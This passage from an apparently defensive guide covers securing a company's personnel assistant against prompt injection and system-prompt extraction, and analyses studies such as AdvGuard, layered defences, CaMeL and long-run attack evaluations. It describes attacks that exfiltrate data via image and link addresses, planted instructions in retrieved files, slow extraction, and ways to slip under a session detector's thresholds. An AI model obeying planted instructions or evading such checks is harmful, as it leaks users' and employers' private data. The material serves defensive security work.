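Disguised wording causes classifiers to miss harmful requests and to flag harmless ones. The compact classifier described in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) missed 4.1% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless ones when the requests were plainly worded. The rates rose to 11.4% and 7.3% when the test also included disguised versions of both.

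Published error rates for similar products can differ widely. Meta's Prompt Guard wrongly flagged an average of 0.93% of harmless prompts in one test from *SelfGrader* (2026). *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports rates between 3.35% and 12.51% for Prompt Guard 2, depending on the harmless text. In that paper's separate test on prompt injection, Prompt Guard 2 reportedly flagged 94% of harmless requests and only 8.5% of attacks. The labels may have been swapped, since reversing the classifier's answers would make it highly accurate.

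An operator has to test a classifier on its own users' questions. Pattern rules are still useful for text with a fixed form, such as passwords in a known format or typed imitations of role markers.

### Allow, rewrite, block or escalate

Redpanda's *Guardrail Policy Reference* lists three actions a gateway can take after its checks: recording a match without intervening, blocking the request, and anonymising sensitive information. Databricks lets operators who write their own checks choose between blocking and sanitising, and runs each check on either the input or the output.

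Rewriting suits a message with one bad part. If Dana pastes her bank details into a question about pay dates, the gateway can mask the account number and forward the rest. Rewriting is a poor response to a suspected attack, because the attack may still work after the gateway removes one phrase.

Escalation sends an uncertain case to a slower check, to a person or to a reduced service. Microsoft (2025) requires the user's approval for some risky actions. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. This safeguard depends on users understanding what they approve. The Hacker News reports an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop that exploits people's trust in confirmation messages.

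When a question looks suspicious, the gateway for Calder Freight's assistant could skip the model and return links to the best-matching passages that the user is allowed to read. The reply would contain no generated text, so the assistant couldn't disclose its system prompt or adopt a new role. An employee with a genuine question would still find the right page of the handbook.

### Screening the answer

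A harmless-looking question can still produce a bad answer, so the gateway also checks the draft. It can look for the system prompt's wording, passwords and claims that the retrieved passages don't support.

Nayan and colleagues tested a filter that removes leaked prompt text from answers. Without a defence, two automated attacks recovered the exact system prompt in 73% to 95% of cases, depending on the attack and the model. The filter reduced this to between 0% and 19%. However, the recovered text's embedding similarity to the original was still 0.33 to 0.63, so the filter was better at removing the prompt's exact wording than its meaning.

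Many assistants display an answer while the model is still writing it. A user may then read part of a leak before the check has received the rest. AWS's *Use cases for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes how operators can configure the check for answers delivered this way. Calder Freight's answers are short, so its gateway can hold each one until the check is complete.

### Links and images

An answer can send data out of the company without anybody copying it. The EchoLeak attack sent data out in the web address of an image. A link can also carry data out, but the user has to click it.

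Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Detecting planted instructions is probabilistic, while removing every image from an answer is deterministic because it works whatever the model wrote.

The guarantee applies only to the cases the rule covers. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), an analysis of that attack, Copilot's link filter missed a standard way to write a link. A list of approved websites can also fail, since one of the later ReLeak attacks sent data out through Microsoft's own Bing service. A rule against composing new addresses wouldn't have stopped ZombieAgent, an attack described in The Hacker News that made ChatGPT spell out data by choosing from ready-made addresses, one for each character.

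The safest rule for Calder Freight is to remove every link and image the model writes. The application can then build citation links from the passages' ID numbers, and those links lead only to the company's own document server.

### Logging

The gateway should record who asked and when, what it decided, which rule or score led to the decision, and which passages the search returned. Microsoft connects its checks to one product that raises alerts about attacks and another that audits prompts and answers. These records let an administrator find a rule that blocks too many people, or an account that was flagged 20 times in a week.

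Before a new rule goes live, the department can run it for a month in the record-only setting that AWS and Redpanda offer, read what it would have blocked, and adjust the rule.

Logs from a personnel assistant are sensitive because employees may ask about an illness or a violent partner. The department should restrict access to the logs and delete the text of questions sooner than the record of decisions. Storing passage numbers instead of passages keeps the log from becoming a second, less protected copy of the knowledge base.

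### A policy for the personnel assistant

Here is a short version of Calder Freight's policy. An arrow marks an action that ends the request.

```
FOR EVERY request, including follow-ups and retries:

  verify the credential; read the user's groups from it
  IF the credential is invalid            -> BLOCK
  IF the message suggests danger          -> SEND emergency contacts
  IF the user is over a limit             -> BLOCK, say when to try again

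  REWRITE the message: mask bank details,
                       remove imitation role markers
  IF the subject is not approved          -> REDIRECT to approved subjects
  IF the attack score is above 0.8
     or the session has a flag            -> ESCALATE: send passage links only,

add the session to the review queue

  search only the documents open to the user's groups
  drop passages that the scanner flags
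  generate a draft

  IF the draft contains system prompt text -> BLOCK, send the fixed refusal
  REWRITE the draft: remove unsupported claims, images and links;
                     add citation links from passage numbers
  SEND the draft

LOG every outcome with its reason
```

The gateway checks for danger before it applies the limits, so that an employee who has used up her questions can still get the emergency numbers. The policy is to block an exchange if the credential is bad, a limit is exceeded or the prompt visibly leaks. A high attack score leads only to escalation, because the score is often wrong.

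### Checking every request

The policy's phrase "follow-ups and retries" addresses a weakness that Varonis found in the consumer version of Copilot and published in January 2026 as an attack called Reprompt. The Hacker News reports that a victim only had to click a link that opened Copilot with an instruction already filled in. Copilot's safeguards against leaking data applied only to the first request. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* reports that in testing, Copilot removed sensitive information on the first attempt and revealed it on the second.

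The attacker's server then sent further instructions, so nobody could tell from the opening request what data the attacker would take. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. A gateway that checks only the opening message of a conversation would have the same weakness. It has to apply its full policy to every later request, including any that software sends without the user typing anything.

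A check that considers each request separately can miss an attack spread over several. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes such a classifier, which misclassifies some prompts that are harmless alone but harmful in the context of the conversation.

### AdvGuard: looking for patterns across a session

Nayan and colleagues built AdvGuard to detect people who extract a system prompt through many related questions. It runs at the gateway and reads only the users' questions, so a company that rents its model can use it.

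First, a small classifier gives each question a risk score from 0 to 1, and AdvGuard blocks any question that scores above 0.8. In tests, this step alone caught at least 95% of the extraction prompts in several collections, but only 69% of attacks mixed into ordinary conversations.

AdvGuard adds questions that pass to a similarity graph, which links similar questions from the same session. It computes an embedding for each new question, finds the most similar earlier one, and links the two if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. It sets this threshold using 10,000 harmless reference questions, so that ordinary questions mostly stay unlinked. AdvGuard then scores each group of linked questions by adding up the similarities on its links.

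Suppose a user rewords the same extraction request 30 times. The 30 versions form a group with 29 links, and if the similarities across those links average 0.8, the group scores 23.2. The user's legitimate questions about leave and pay form five small groups, which score 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.4.

A statistical filter then looks for a group that stands out. AdvGuard uses Grubbs' test, which measures how far the largest score is from the average:

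$$G = \frac{s_{\max} - \bar{s}}{\mathrm{SD}}$$

Here *s*_max is the largest score, s̄ is the average and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. The six scores average 4.6, with a standard deviation of 9.1, so *G* is 2.04. This is above 1.94, the cut-off for six groups at AdvGuard's 1% significance level, so the large group goes on to the last step. The test needs other groups for comparison, so it can't single out an attack in a session where nothing else is linked.

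A harmless user can also produce a large group. Dana could do so by asking for 30 small changes to a letter about her leave. The last step is a graph classifier, a small neural network that learns from the arrangement of the links as well as their strength. A chain, where each question most resembles the one before it, can have the same score as a star, where every question resembles the same central one, so the filter can't tell them apart. To make the arrangement explicit, AdvGuard turns each link into a point and connects two points if their links share a question. The network then passes information between neighbouring points three times, averages the result and labels the group harmless or hostile. If the group is labelled hostile, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

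On one set of real conversations, the statistical filter wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless questions, and adding the graph classifier reduced this to about 3.2%.

### How well AdvGuard works

The main test mixed questions from four automated attack tools with five kinds of harmless text, with nine harmless texts for every hostile question. AdvGuard caught between 91.14% and 100% of the hostile questions, and its false positive rate was at most 3.40%. Against the tool LeakAgent, Prompt Guard 2 caught about 35% of the hostile questions, LLM Guard about 72%, and AdvGuard at least 94%.

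The highest false positive rates came from school mathematics problems, which tend to resemble one another. The rate stayed below 1% for the other four kinds of text. Calder Freight's employees ask about a few subjects, so their questions may also link up more often than general conversation would. The department would need to set the threshold using its own questions. It would also need examples in other languages, since all the test prompts were in English.

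AdvGuard took 32.96 milliseconds per question on average, and 99% of questions took less than 99 milliseconds. A user wouldn't notice the delay.

Nayan and colleagues also put AdvGuard between four models and two attack tools that revise their questions after each reply. The tools recovered the exact system prompt in at most 1% of cases, compared with 73% to 95% without a defence. A continuous copy of the prompt appeared in the recovered text in 1% to 9% of cases. PromptKeeper, which rewrites suspicious answers, achieved similar results but needs more access to the model. The four models are small and old (one is GPT-2, from 2019), so it is uncertain how much a current model would have leaked without a defence.

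These attackers adapted to replies but did not design their attacks around how AdvGuard works. The graph steps begin only when a group contains 30 questions, and AdvGuard then checks the group after every ten new ones. An attacker who needs 15 attempts faces only the first classifier. One whose questions look unrelated to each other may never form a large enough group. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but argue that avoiding every pattern requires many more questions. *HE-Guardrail*, however, cites Wang and colleagues, who found session-level defences against jailbreaks substantially vulnerable to adaptive attacks over several turns.

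AdvGuard does not cover attacks that arrive only through retrieved documents or tools, because it never receives that text. It also does not cover collusion across accounts or separate sessions. For example, if three contractors each asked ten questions and compared the answers, their activity would appear as three short, unrelated histories.

### When attacks are rare

In AdvGuard's main test, one question in ten was hostile. Real traffic at a company like Calder Freight would contain far fewer attacks, which changes the meaning of a flag. If *p* is the share of hostile questions, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

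$$\frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose 100 of 100,000 questions are hostile. At 91.14% recall and a 3.4% false positive rate, the results are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 91 | 9 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 3,397 | 96,503 | 99,900 |
| Total | 3,488 | 96,512 | 100,000 |

Only 91 of 3,488 flags (2.6%) are correct. In the test's own mixture, the same two rates would make about 75% of flags correct.

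The calculation is somewhat unfair to AdvGuard because it combines rates from different tests. In the test with 91.14% recall, the false positive rate rounded to zero. Better recall wouldn't help much, since only 2.9% of flags would be correct even if AdvGuard caught all 100 attacks. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise the share of correct flags to about 48%, so an operator should focus on reducing false positives.

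If the gateway blocked every flagged question, it would refuse about 37 legitimate questions for each attack it stopped. AdvGuard is harsher, because it ends the session when the graph classifier returns a hostile label. Dana could lose access to the assistant because she kept revising a letter. Calder Freight's policy therefore sends flagged users links to passages. The 91 caught attacks produce no generated text to exploit, and the people who asked the other 3,397 questions can still find their answers, though less conveniently.

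Whether a person can review the flags depends on the number of questions. At 1,000 questions a week, Calder Freight would have about 35 flags a week, roughly one of them correct. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 70 minutes. A bank with 100,000 questions a day would need 116 hours of review every day.

Reviewing accounts is more efficient than reviewing single questions, because an attacker usually tries more than once. If the classifier's errors were independent, a legitimate user who asked ten questions would draw three or more flags only about 0.4% of the time. But someone with an unusual writing style may set off the classifier repeatedly, so several flags are weak grounds for accusing anyone, though they are a good reason for the department to look at the account.

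### When retrieval happens behind the gateway

What the gateway can check depends on where it sits.

| Position of the gateway | What it receives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Between the user and the application | The credential, the question and the finished answer | The searches, the passages and the assembled context |
| Between the application and the model | The assembled context and the draft | The searches, and the user's identity unless the application passes it on |

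In the first position, the insurer's planted instruction enters the context after the gateway has finished its input checks, so the gateway can catch it only through its effects on the answer. But an answer that recommends the insurer's plan may contain no forbidden words, suspicious links or unsupported claims.

The second position helps only if the checks cover the passages. AWS's guidance on tags suggests that an operator may leave search results from trusted sources unchecked to save time and money. The insurer's brochure is in a trusted folder, so it could go unchecked. In one of its main interfaces, Microsoft checks the latest user message by default, so an application that supplies passages elsewhere can't assume they are checked. Microsoft's Prompt Shields can look for document attacks in the user's input and in tool responses, but the checks on tool responses are available only for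 agents, and only as a preview. Calder Freight's simplest remedy is to call the passage scanner directly from the application, after the search and before the passages reach the model.

The search can also differ from what the user typed. AWS's *Configure and customize queries and response generation* describes an option that splits a complex question into several smaller ones and searches for each. A gateway in front of the application counts this as one request, although the search may return passages for all the smaller questions. The daily cap on questions therefore gives less protection against copying the knowledge base than it appears to, and the application should also limit the number of passages retrieved per user.

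The same page describes a feature in which a model writes the search filter from the user's question. This may be convenient for narrowing a search to one year or one product, but it shouldn't be used for permissions, because a contractor could influence the filter through the wording of his question. The application should build the permission filter in ordinary code, using the groups in the credential the gateway verified.

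## How the controls work together, and what tests show

Calder Freight now has a permission filter, reviewed sources, a passage scanner, a gateway policy and a claim check. Each has gaps, so the personnel department needs to know what happens when an attempt gets past one.

### Three attempts on the personnel assistant

The following three attempts are invented examples. A contractor claims to be the assistant's administrator and asks for the notes on a colleague's dispute. An employee asks 20 questions over a week to work out the hidden rules. Somebody adds a line to the sickness policy telling assistants to send people's medical certificates to an outside web address.

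| Attempt | First control to act | Its decision | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed authority | Identity check at the gateway | The credential puts him in the contractors' group, whatever he types. | With a stolen credential, the permission filter would admit the notes. Only the usage limits and the log remain. |
| Slow extraction | Attack classifier at the gateway | Each question scores below 0.8, so the gateway forwards it. | The session check, the search for system prompt text and the claim check |
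| Planted instruction | Review and scan in quarantine | The file stays out of the index if either one finds the line. | The passage scanner, the model's training and the removal of links |

If the contractor's credential is his own, the model may still treat his message as true, but the permission filter has kept the dispute notes out of the context. The model could invent a dispute, but the claim check should remove it. At worst, he gets an unusually deferential answer about site rules.

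The employee with 20 questions will probably learn something about the hidden rules, because a session check like AdvGuard examines a group of related questions only when it reaches 30. The claim check can remove a sentence that describes the rules, but the approved refusals bypass that check, and he can note which questions produce one. The department has prepared for this by keeping passwords and permissions out of the system prompt, so he can work out only a rough version of rules that employees could safely see.

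The planted line is the most dangerous of these attempts. Once the file is in the index, the claim check helps the attacker, because the policy does contain the address and so supports the claim. The gateway removes the link from the answer, but the model may also write the address as plain text, which an employee could copy into a browser. The department could strip every outside address, but this would also remove some legitimate ones. It would be better to have a careful reviewer check files before they are indexed.

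### Ahmed and colleagues' three layers

Ahmed and colleagues measured several controls separately and together. They tested a customer-support assistant that retrieved three passages per question from a set of 500 documents.

The input layer undoes common disguises in the user's message, such as Base64 encoding, and compares the text with known attack patterns. A small classifier then estimates the probability of an attack. The layer can forward the message with or without a warning flag, replace the suspicious part, or refuse the message.

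The context layer adds Ahmed and colleagues' source labels and their debatable ranking, which puts retrieved passages above users. It also checks each passage against a shorter list of attack patterns and removes or marks any passage that matches.

The output layer blocks a draft if its cosine similarity to the system prompt is 0.85 or more. It also blocks drafts that contain phrases typical of an assistant that has accepted new instructions, and drafts that Llama Guard 2, a classifier for harmful content, scores at 0.5 or more. It then compares the draft with a sample answer written in the proper role, and sends the draft for review if their embeddings are too far apart. The input classifier is retrained each month on logs from all the layers.

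The dataset has 5,080 samples, of which 2,840 are attacks and 2,240 are harmless questions. Ahmed and colleagues used 90% of them for training and tuning. The results come from the other 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions, which they ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The middle column of the table is calculated from the single-layer results, as explained below.

| Layers in use | Attack success rate | Expected if layers were independent | Harmless questions wrongly blocked |
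|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | – | 0.0% |
| Input | 44.2% | – | 5.1% |
| Context | 51.8% | – | 1.3% |
| Output | 38.6% | – | 6.7% |
| Input and context | 31.5% | 32.1% | 5.8% |
| Input and output | 26.7% | 23.9% | 6.9% |
| Context and output | 22.4% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% | 4.8% |

Ahmed and colleagues ran NeMo Guardrails, an open-source product, with its default protections. It let 35.1% of attacks succeed and wrongly blocked 8.4% of harmless questions. They recommend the context and output layers for an operator who can install only two. That pair would wrongly block about 74 of every 1,000 harmless questions, compared with 48 for the full framework.

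The full framework added a median delay of 61.2 milliseconds: 20.5 for the input layer, 11.5 for the context layer and 29.2 for the output layer. That is small next to the 300 to 2,000 milliseconds a model typically needs to answer. The reported 95th percentile, 97.4 milliseconds, is the sum of the components' 95th percentiles, which probably overstates the delay because the components are rarely all slow at once. But the test handled one request at a time on dedicated hardware, and a busy gateway could be slower.

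Ahmed and colleagues sorted the 32 attacks that got through by cause.

| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New wording that the input layer missed | 12 | 37.5% |
| Implicit instructions in retrieved passages | 8 | 25.0% |
| Departures from the role too small for the output layer's threshold | 7 | 21.9% |
| Attacks that built up over several turns | 5 | 15.6% |

One implicit instruction, a bracketed remark at the end of a retrieved FAQ item, suggested a different style of response. It contained no explicit order, so no pattern matched it.

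### Checking the claims

In Ahmed and colleagues' table, the layers together reduce attack success by less than the sum of their individual reductions, although the paper claims the opposite. The layers reduce attack success by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points when used alone, which add up to 79.6, but by 60.1 points when used together. The combined reduction could not have exceeded the sum, because attack success started at 71.4%.

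Independence is a more useful comparison. If each layer let through the same fraction of attacks whatever the other layers had already stopped, the expected result would be

$$71.4\% \times \frac{44.2}{71.4} \times \frac{51.8}{71.4} \times \frac{38.6}{71.4} \approx 17.3\%$$

The measured 11.3% is better than independence would predict. This can happen when the controls stop different attacks. For example, if half of all attacks came from users and half from documents, one control might stop all the attacks from users and another all those from documents. Each control alone would let 50% of attacks succeed. Independence would predict 25% for the pair, but the true figure would be zero.

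The context and output layers together did better than expected if layers failed independently. Input and output together did slightly worse, perhaps because those two layers share an embedding model and so miss some of the same attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) similarly argues that a detection signal with a different mechanism adds more than a stronger version of an existing one. But with only 284 test attacks, the 11.3% could easily be off by four percentage points in either direction, so small differences between pairs are weak evidence.

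The size of the dataset is also unclear. The paper lists 612 attacks from public benchmarks, 188 written by an expert and 1,440 paraphrases. These add up to 2,240, 600 fewer than in the table of attack categories. The paper doesn't mention keeping paraphrases of the same attack together when splitting the data into training and test sets. If the split was random, a test attack with two other versions had a 96% chance of having at least one of them in the training data. The input classifier would then have been tested on attacks very similar to those it was trained on.

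The false positive rates are harder to believe. The input layer alone wrongly blocked 5.1% of harmless questions. Later layers cannot unblock a question, yet the full framework's rate is 4.8%. Ahmed and colleagues say the rate is low because the context layer reduces the number of attacks that reach the output layer, but they measured the rate on harmless questions only, so that can't be the reason. The input layer may have run with different settings, or the figures may come from separate runs. Out of 224 questions, the gap between 5.1% and 4.8% is less than one question, but the gap between 7.4% and 4.8% is about six.

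Two of the three success measures also favour the defence. The scorer counts a system prompt leak only if the answer's similarity to the prompt is at least 0.85, the same threshold at which the output layer blocks answers. If both use the same embeddings, the layer will already have blocked every leak the scorer would count, and both will miss looser paraphrases. Similarly, Llama Guard 2 blocks harmful answers and also judges whether any got through. The paper reports that the remaining attack success rate is lowest for data leaks and credits the similarity check, but the scoring could produce the same result. Only the third measure, whether the model abandoned its role, had a separate judge, GPT-4o.

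The failure analysis also has problems. Every test was a single message, so no failure could have come from an attack over several turns, yet the analysis lists five. The 32 failures are 11.3% of 284, but three models with that average rate would have produced about 96. The paper doesn't explain which failures the analysis covers.

The layered design is also less new than Ahmed and colleagues suggest. They write that no published framework combines all three mechanisms, but *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) had already described input filtering, a ranking of instructions in the prompt, and checks on the response.

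Each added layer still reduced attack success, and the drop is too large for the errors above to explain easily. But 11.3% is a poor forecast for a current assistant, because the models were old and the attackers did not adapt to refusals. Attackers who do adapt defeat many defences that score well on fixed tests, although Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that some designs that restrict what an assistant can do still gave protection.

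### Controls that hold when the model is fooled

Many controls work only if the model obeys the operator, including the rules in the system prompt, the labels on retrieved text, and any training to rank instructions. Classifiers, passage scanners and claim checks don't depend on the model's obedience, but they have to judge text correctly, and an attacker can try to mislead them too. Other controls work equally well even if the model does exactly what the attacker wants.

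| Control | What a fooled model still can't do | What the attacker may still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Reading rights applied before the context | Quote a passage the user may not read | Misuse of passages the user may read |
| No tools for sending or changing anything | Send an email or edit a leave record | A false or hostile answer |
| Removal of links and images | Make a browser send data out | A plain-text address that someone copies |
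| Passwords kept outside the context | Reveal them | Disclosure of the role and rules |

These guarantees depend on correct configuration, including up-to-date permissions. Permissions are still easier to check than a model's behavior, because an administrator can inspect a group list but nobody can list every sentence that might make the model ignore its instructions.

Microsoft advises organisations to expect some injections to succeed and to combine probabilistic and deterministic defences. Its account of information-flow control describes a policy engine that uses labels an attacker can't change to decide where data may go. At Calder Freight, a dispute note could carry the label "personnel department only". The application would then keep the note's contents out of shared documents, even if the model gave a convincing reason to include them.

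In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared both types of control under much longer attacks than most studies use. They put three invented secrets in a system prompt and had one instance of Gemini 2.5 Pro attack another, both with safety filters off, making ten attempts per round. The attacker kept its best attempts, rewrote them and tried new approaches.

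After 25 rounds, only the configuration with no defence had leaked all three secrets. In longer runs, a screen on the user's input failed at round 39 and written security rules at round 49. Marking the user's text with delimiters lasted until round 84, a written ranking of instructions until round 247, and rules at both ends of the prompt until round 277. Only the configurations with an output filter, which blocked any answer containing pieces of the system prompt, lasted 500 rounds without a recorded leak. With every defence except that filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked something, but none leaked a secret.

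The filter's result needs a caveat similar to the one about Ahmed and colleagues' scoring, because both the filter and the scorer looked for exact text and would miss a secret that the model had paraphrased or encoded. The paper also reports a total of 15,000 attempts, but six runs of 5,000 make 30,000. Some of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells testing tools that the paper recommends.

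### Designs that limit what text can do

A designer can go further and structure the whole application to limit what untrusted text can cause. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any harmful action once a model has read it. They doubt that general-purpose assistants can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so their six patterns restrict what an assistant can do.

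| Pattern | How it works | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results. | Text in the results can't influence the model. | It handles only requests the designer foresaw. |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data. | Planted text can't add an action. | The plan can't adapt to what the model finds. |
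| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted result, such as yes or no. | A bad document affects only its own result. | The task has to split neatly. |
| Dual model | One model uses tools but never reads outside text. Another reads it but has no tools. | The model that reads can't act. | The application is more complex. |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside data. | Planted text can't rewrite the program. | The model must plan without seeing the data. |
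| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes the answer. | The user's wording can't steer the answer directly. | The answer can't respond to details the user gave. |

Context minimisation suits an assistant that answers from documents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a chatbot for medicine leaflets that uses a model to find the relevant parts of a leaflet and then shows only those parts, so any text the user receives comes from the leaflet. A hostile user can still distort the selection, for example by getting the model to leave out a warning. Calder Freight's gateway does something similar when it sends a suspicious user links to passages instead of a written answer.

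In a friendlier version, the model summarises the selected parts without seeing the question, so the contractor's claim to be an administrator never reaches the model that writes the answer. However, if Dana writes that she has worked for the company for eight months and asks whether she can take parental leave, the summary will state the one-year condition, but she will have to apply it herself. That seems acceptable for a leave policy but would be annoying for anything complicated.

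This pattern protects the answer from the user, but not from the documents. The leaflet example assumes the leaflets are trustworthy, because regulators watch them closely. If the sickness policy contains a planted line, a model that summarises the policy will still read that line, and displaying the original text may show it to the employee.

### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the dual-model and code-then-execute patterns. Suppose the department gives its assistant a tool for sending email, and Dana asks it to tell her manager the notice period for parental leave.

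1. A privileged model reads Dana's request, but no documents, and writes a short program. The program searches the handbook, extracts the notice period and emails it to her manager.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the passage and extracts the notice period.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.
4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the operator's policy. For example, the policy could require the recipient's address to come from the staff directory.

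A planted instruction in the handbook can't make the program send a second email, because the privileged model never reads it. The instruction could still make the quarantined model report two weeks instead of ten. It could also affect which branch of the program runs, if the privileged model wrote a branch that depends on the passage. The guarantee therefore covers which actions are possible, but not whether the answer is true. The policy checks can also limit where data goes.

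CaMeL would add little to Calder Freight's current assistant. The assistant has no tools beyond search, so a planted instruction already can't make it send anything. Its main remaining danger is a misleading answer, and Tallam and Miller, two researchers from a security company, point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) that CaMeL doesn't inspect the final output. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so it does nothing about role override by users. Tallam and Miller propose screening the request and checking the answer, which would bring back controls that can misjudge text.

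CaMeL also makes an assistant less capable, because the privileged model has to plan around information it can't read. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it with five models on 112 workplace tasks in which one assistant delegates to four others. Task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The models also needed full descriptions, written in advance, of what each tool returns.

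*AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a rival defence, tested CaMeL on simulated tasks in office work, messaging, travel and banking. No attack succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL completed 38.0% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 57.6% for an undefended assistant. Under attack, CaMeL completed 42.5% and the undefended assistant 42.7%, because the attacks also disrupted the undefended assistant's work. CaMeL therefore reduces task completion most in assistants that are rarely attacked.

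Tallam and Miller add that the two-model design roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that every tool needs its own policy, which somebody has to maintain. A simpler version may lose the benefit. *INFUSE* (2026) kept only a CaMeL-style gate on operating-system commands and measured almost no change in attack success, though that result applies to the simplified gate and not to CaMeL itself.

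The guarantee can also break when protected assistants work together. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a database assistant returned job applicants' details that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating assistant put the text into its request to a notification assistant, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the data to an outsider, even though each assistant was running CaMeL correctly. The remedy was to send instructions and data through separate channels and have the interpreter enforce the separation. In the researchers' tests, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each assistant and 0% with the separate channels. The separation reduced success on the workplace tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

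If Calder Freight later lets another assistant call this one, it will need the same separation.

### A test plan for the assistant

The department should test each aim through each channel, which gives six combinations, and report the results separately because an overall success rate can hide a weakness in one combination. Suppose it makes 60 attempts at each and 18 of the 360 succeed, for an overall rate of 5%. If all 18 are planted instructions that override the assistant's role, that attack succeeds 30% of the time. Sixty attempts are about the minimum for a useful result. If the true success rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no successes in 60 independent attempts would be 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5%.

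Testers should submit indirect attempts through the real upload process, in files that look like the company's own, so that the test covers review, splitting and search. They should then ask ordinary questions that trigger the attempts, including vague ones. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when a user names no action and asks the assistant to follow whatever the document says. A new employee could reasonably make such a request, for example "Do what the induction checklist tells me."

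For direct attempts, the department should score each tester's whole session rather than individual replies. The tester gets a fixed allowance, say 100 messages over several days, and may change approach after each reply. In the test by Deep and colleagues, several weak defences would have looked reasonably good if testing had stopped after 25 rounds.

The scoring should not use the same check as the defence. One simple method is to put invented facts, such as a 37-week leave entitlement that exists nowhere else, in restricted test documents. An answer that mentions 37 weeks reveals a leak however the model words it. People should also read a sample of the answers, including some that the automatic scorer passed.

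The department should run the same attempts in a test copy of the system with the controls switched off. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that none of their attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so no defence could have shown an improvement on that model. Switching off one control at a time then shows what each adds to the rest. Each test needs several runs. *AttriGuard* reports differences between runs even with fixed settings, probably because providers send requests to different machines or versions.

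Controls that don't depend on the model need direct tests, because waiting for an attack to fool the model is slow. To test the output checks, a tester can write a draft answer by hand that contains a forbidden link, an image and a piece of the system prompt, then run the checks on it. To test reading rights, the tester signs in as a member of each group and inspects the passages that enter the context, not just the answer. Any forbidden passage in the context is a failure, even if the model doesn't use it in the answer.

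The department should test legitimate requests as carefully as attacks. It should collect about 1,000 real questions, remove personal details, and include the languages its drivers use. It should add awkward but proper requests, such as questions about what the assistant can do, long series of small changes to a letter, and messages from people in distress. At a false positive rate of 5%, a sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The department should count unhelpful answers as well as refusals, because a control can spoil an answer without blocking it.

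Each change to the system calls for some of these tests again.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new version from the supplier | All of them |
| Edited system prompt or gateway rule | Direct attempts and legitimate questions |
| New embedding model or way of splitting documents | Indirect attempts, reading rights and legitimate questions |
| New folder or supplier of documents | Source review, indirect attempts and reading rights |
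| New tool, or another assistant that can call this one | All of them, with new attempts that target the connection |

The staff who adjust the controls should not see all the test attempts. If they tune the gateway until it blocks every attempt on a known list, a perfect score on that list is little evidence that it will stop the next attacker. Someone else should withhold some of the attempts and periodically replace them with new ones, including any found in the assistant's logs.
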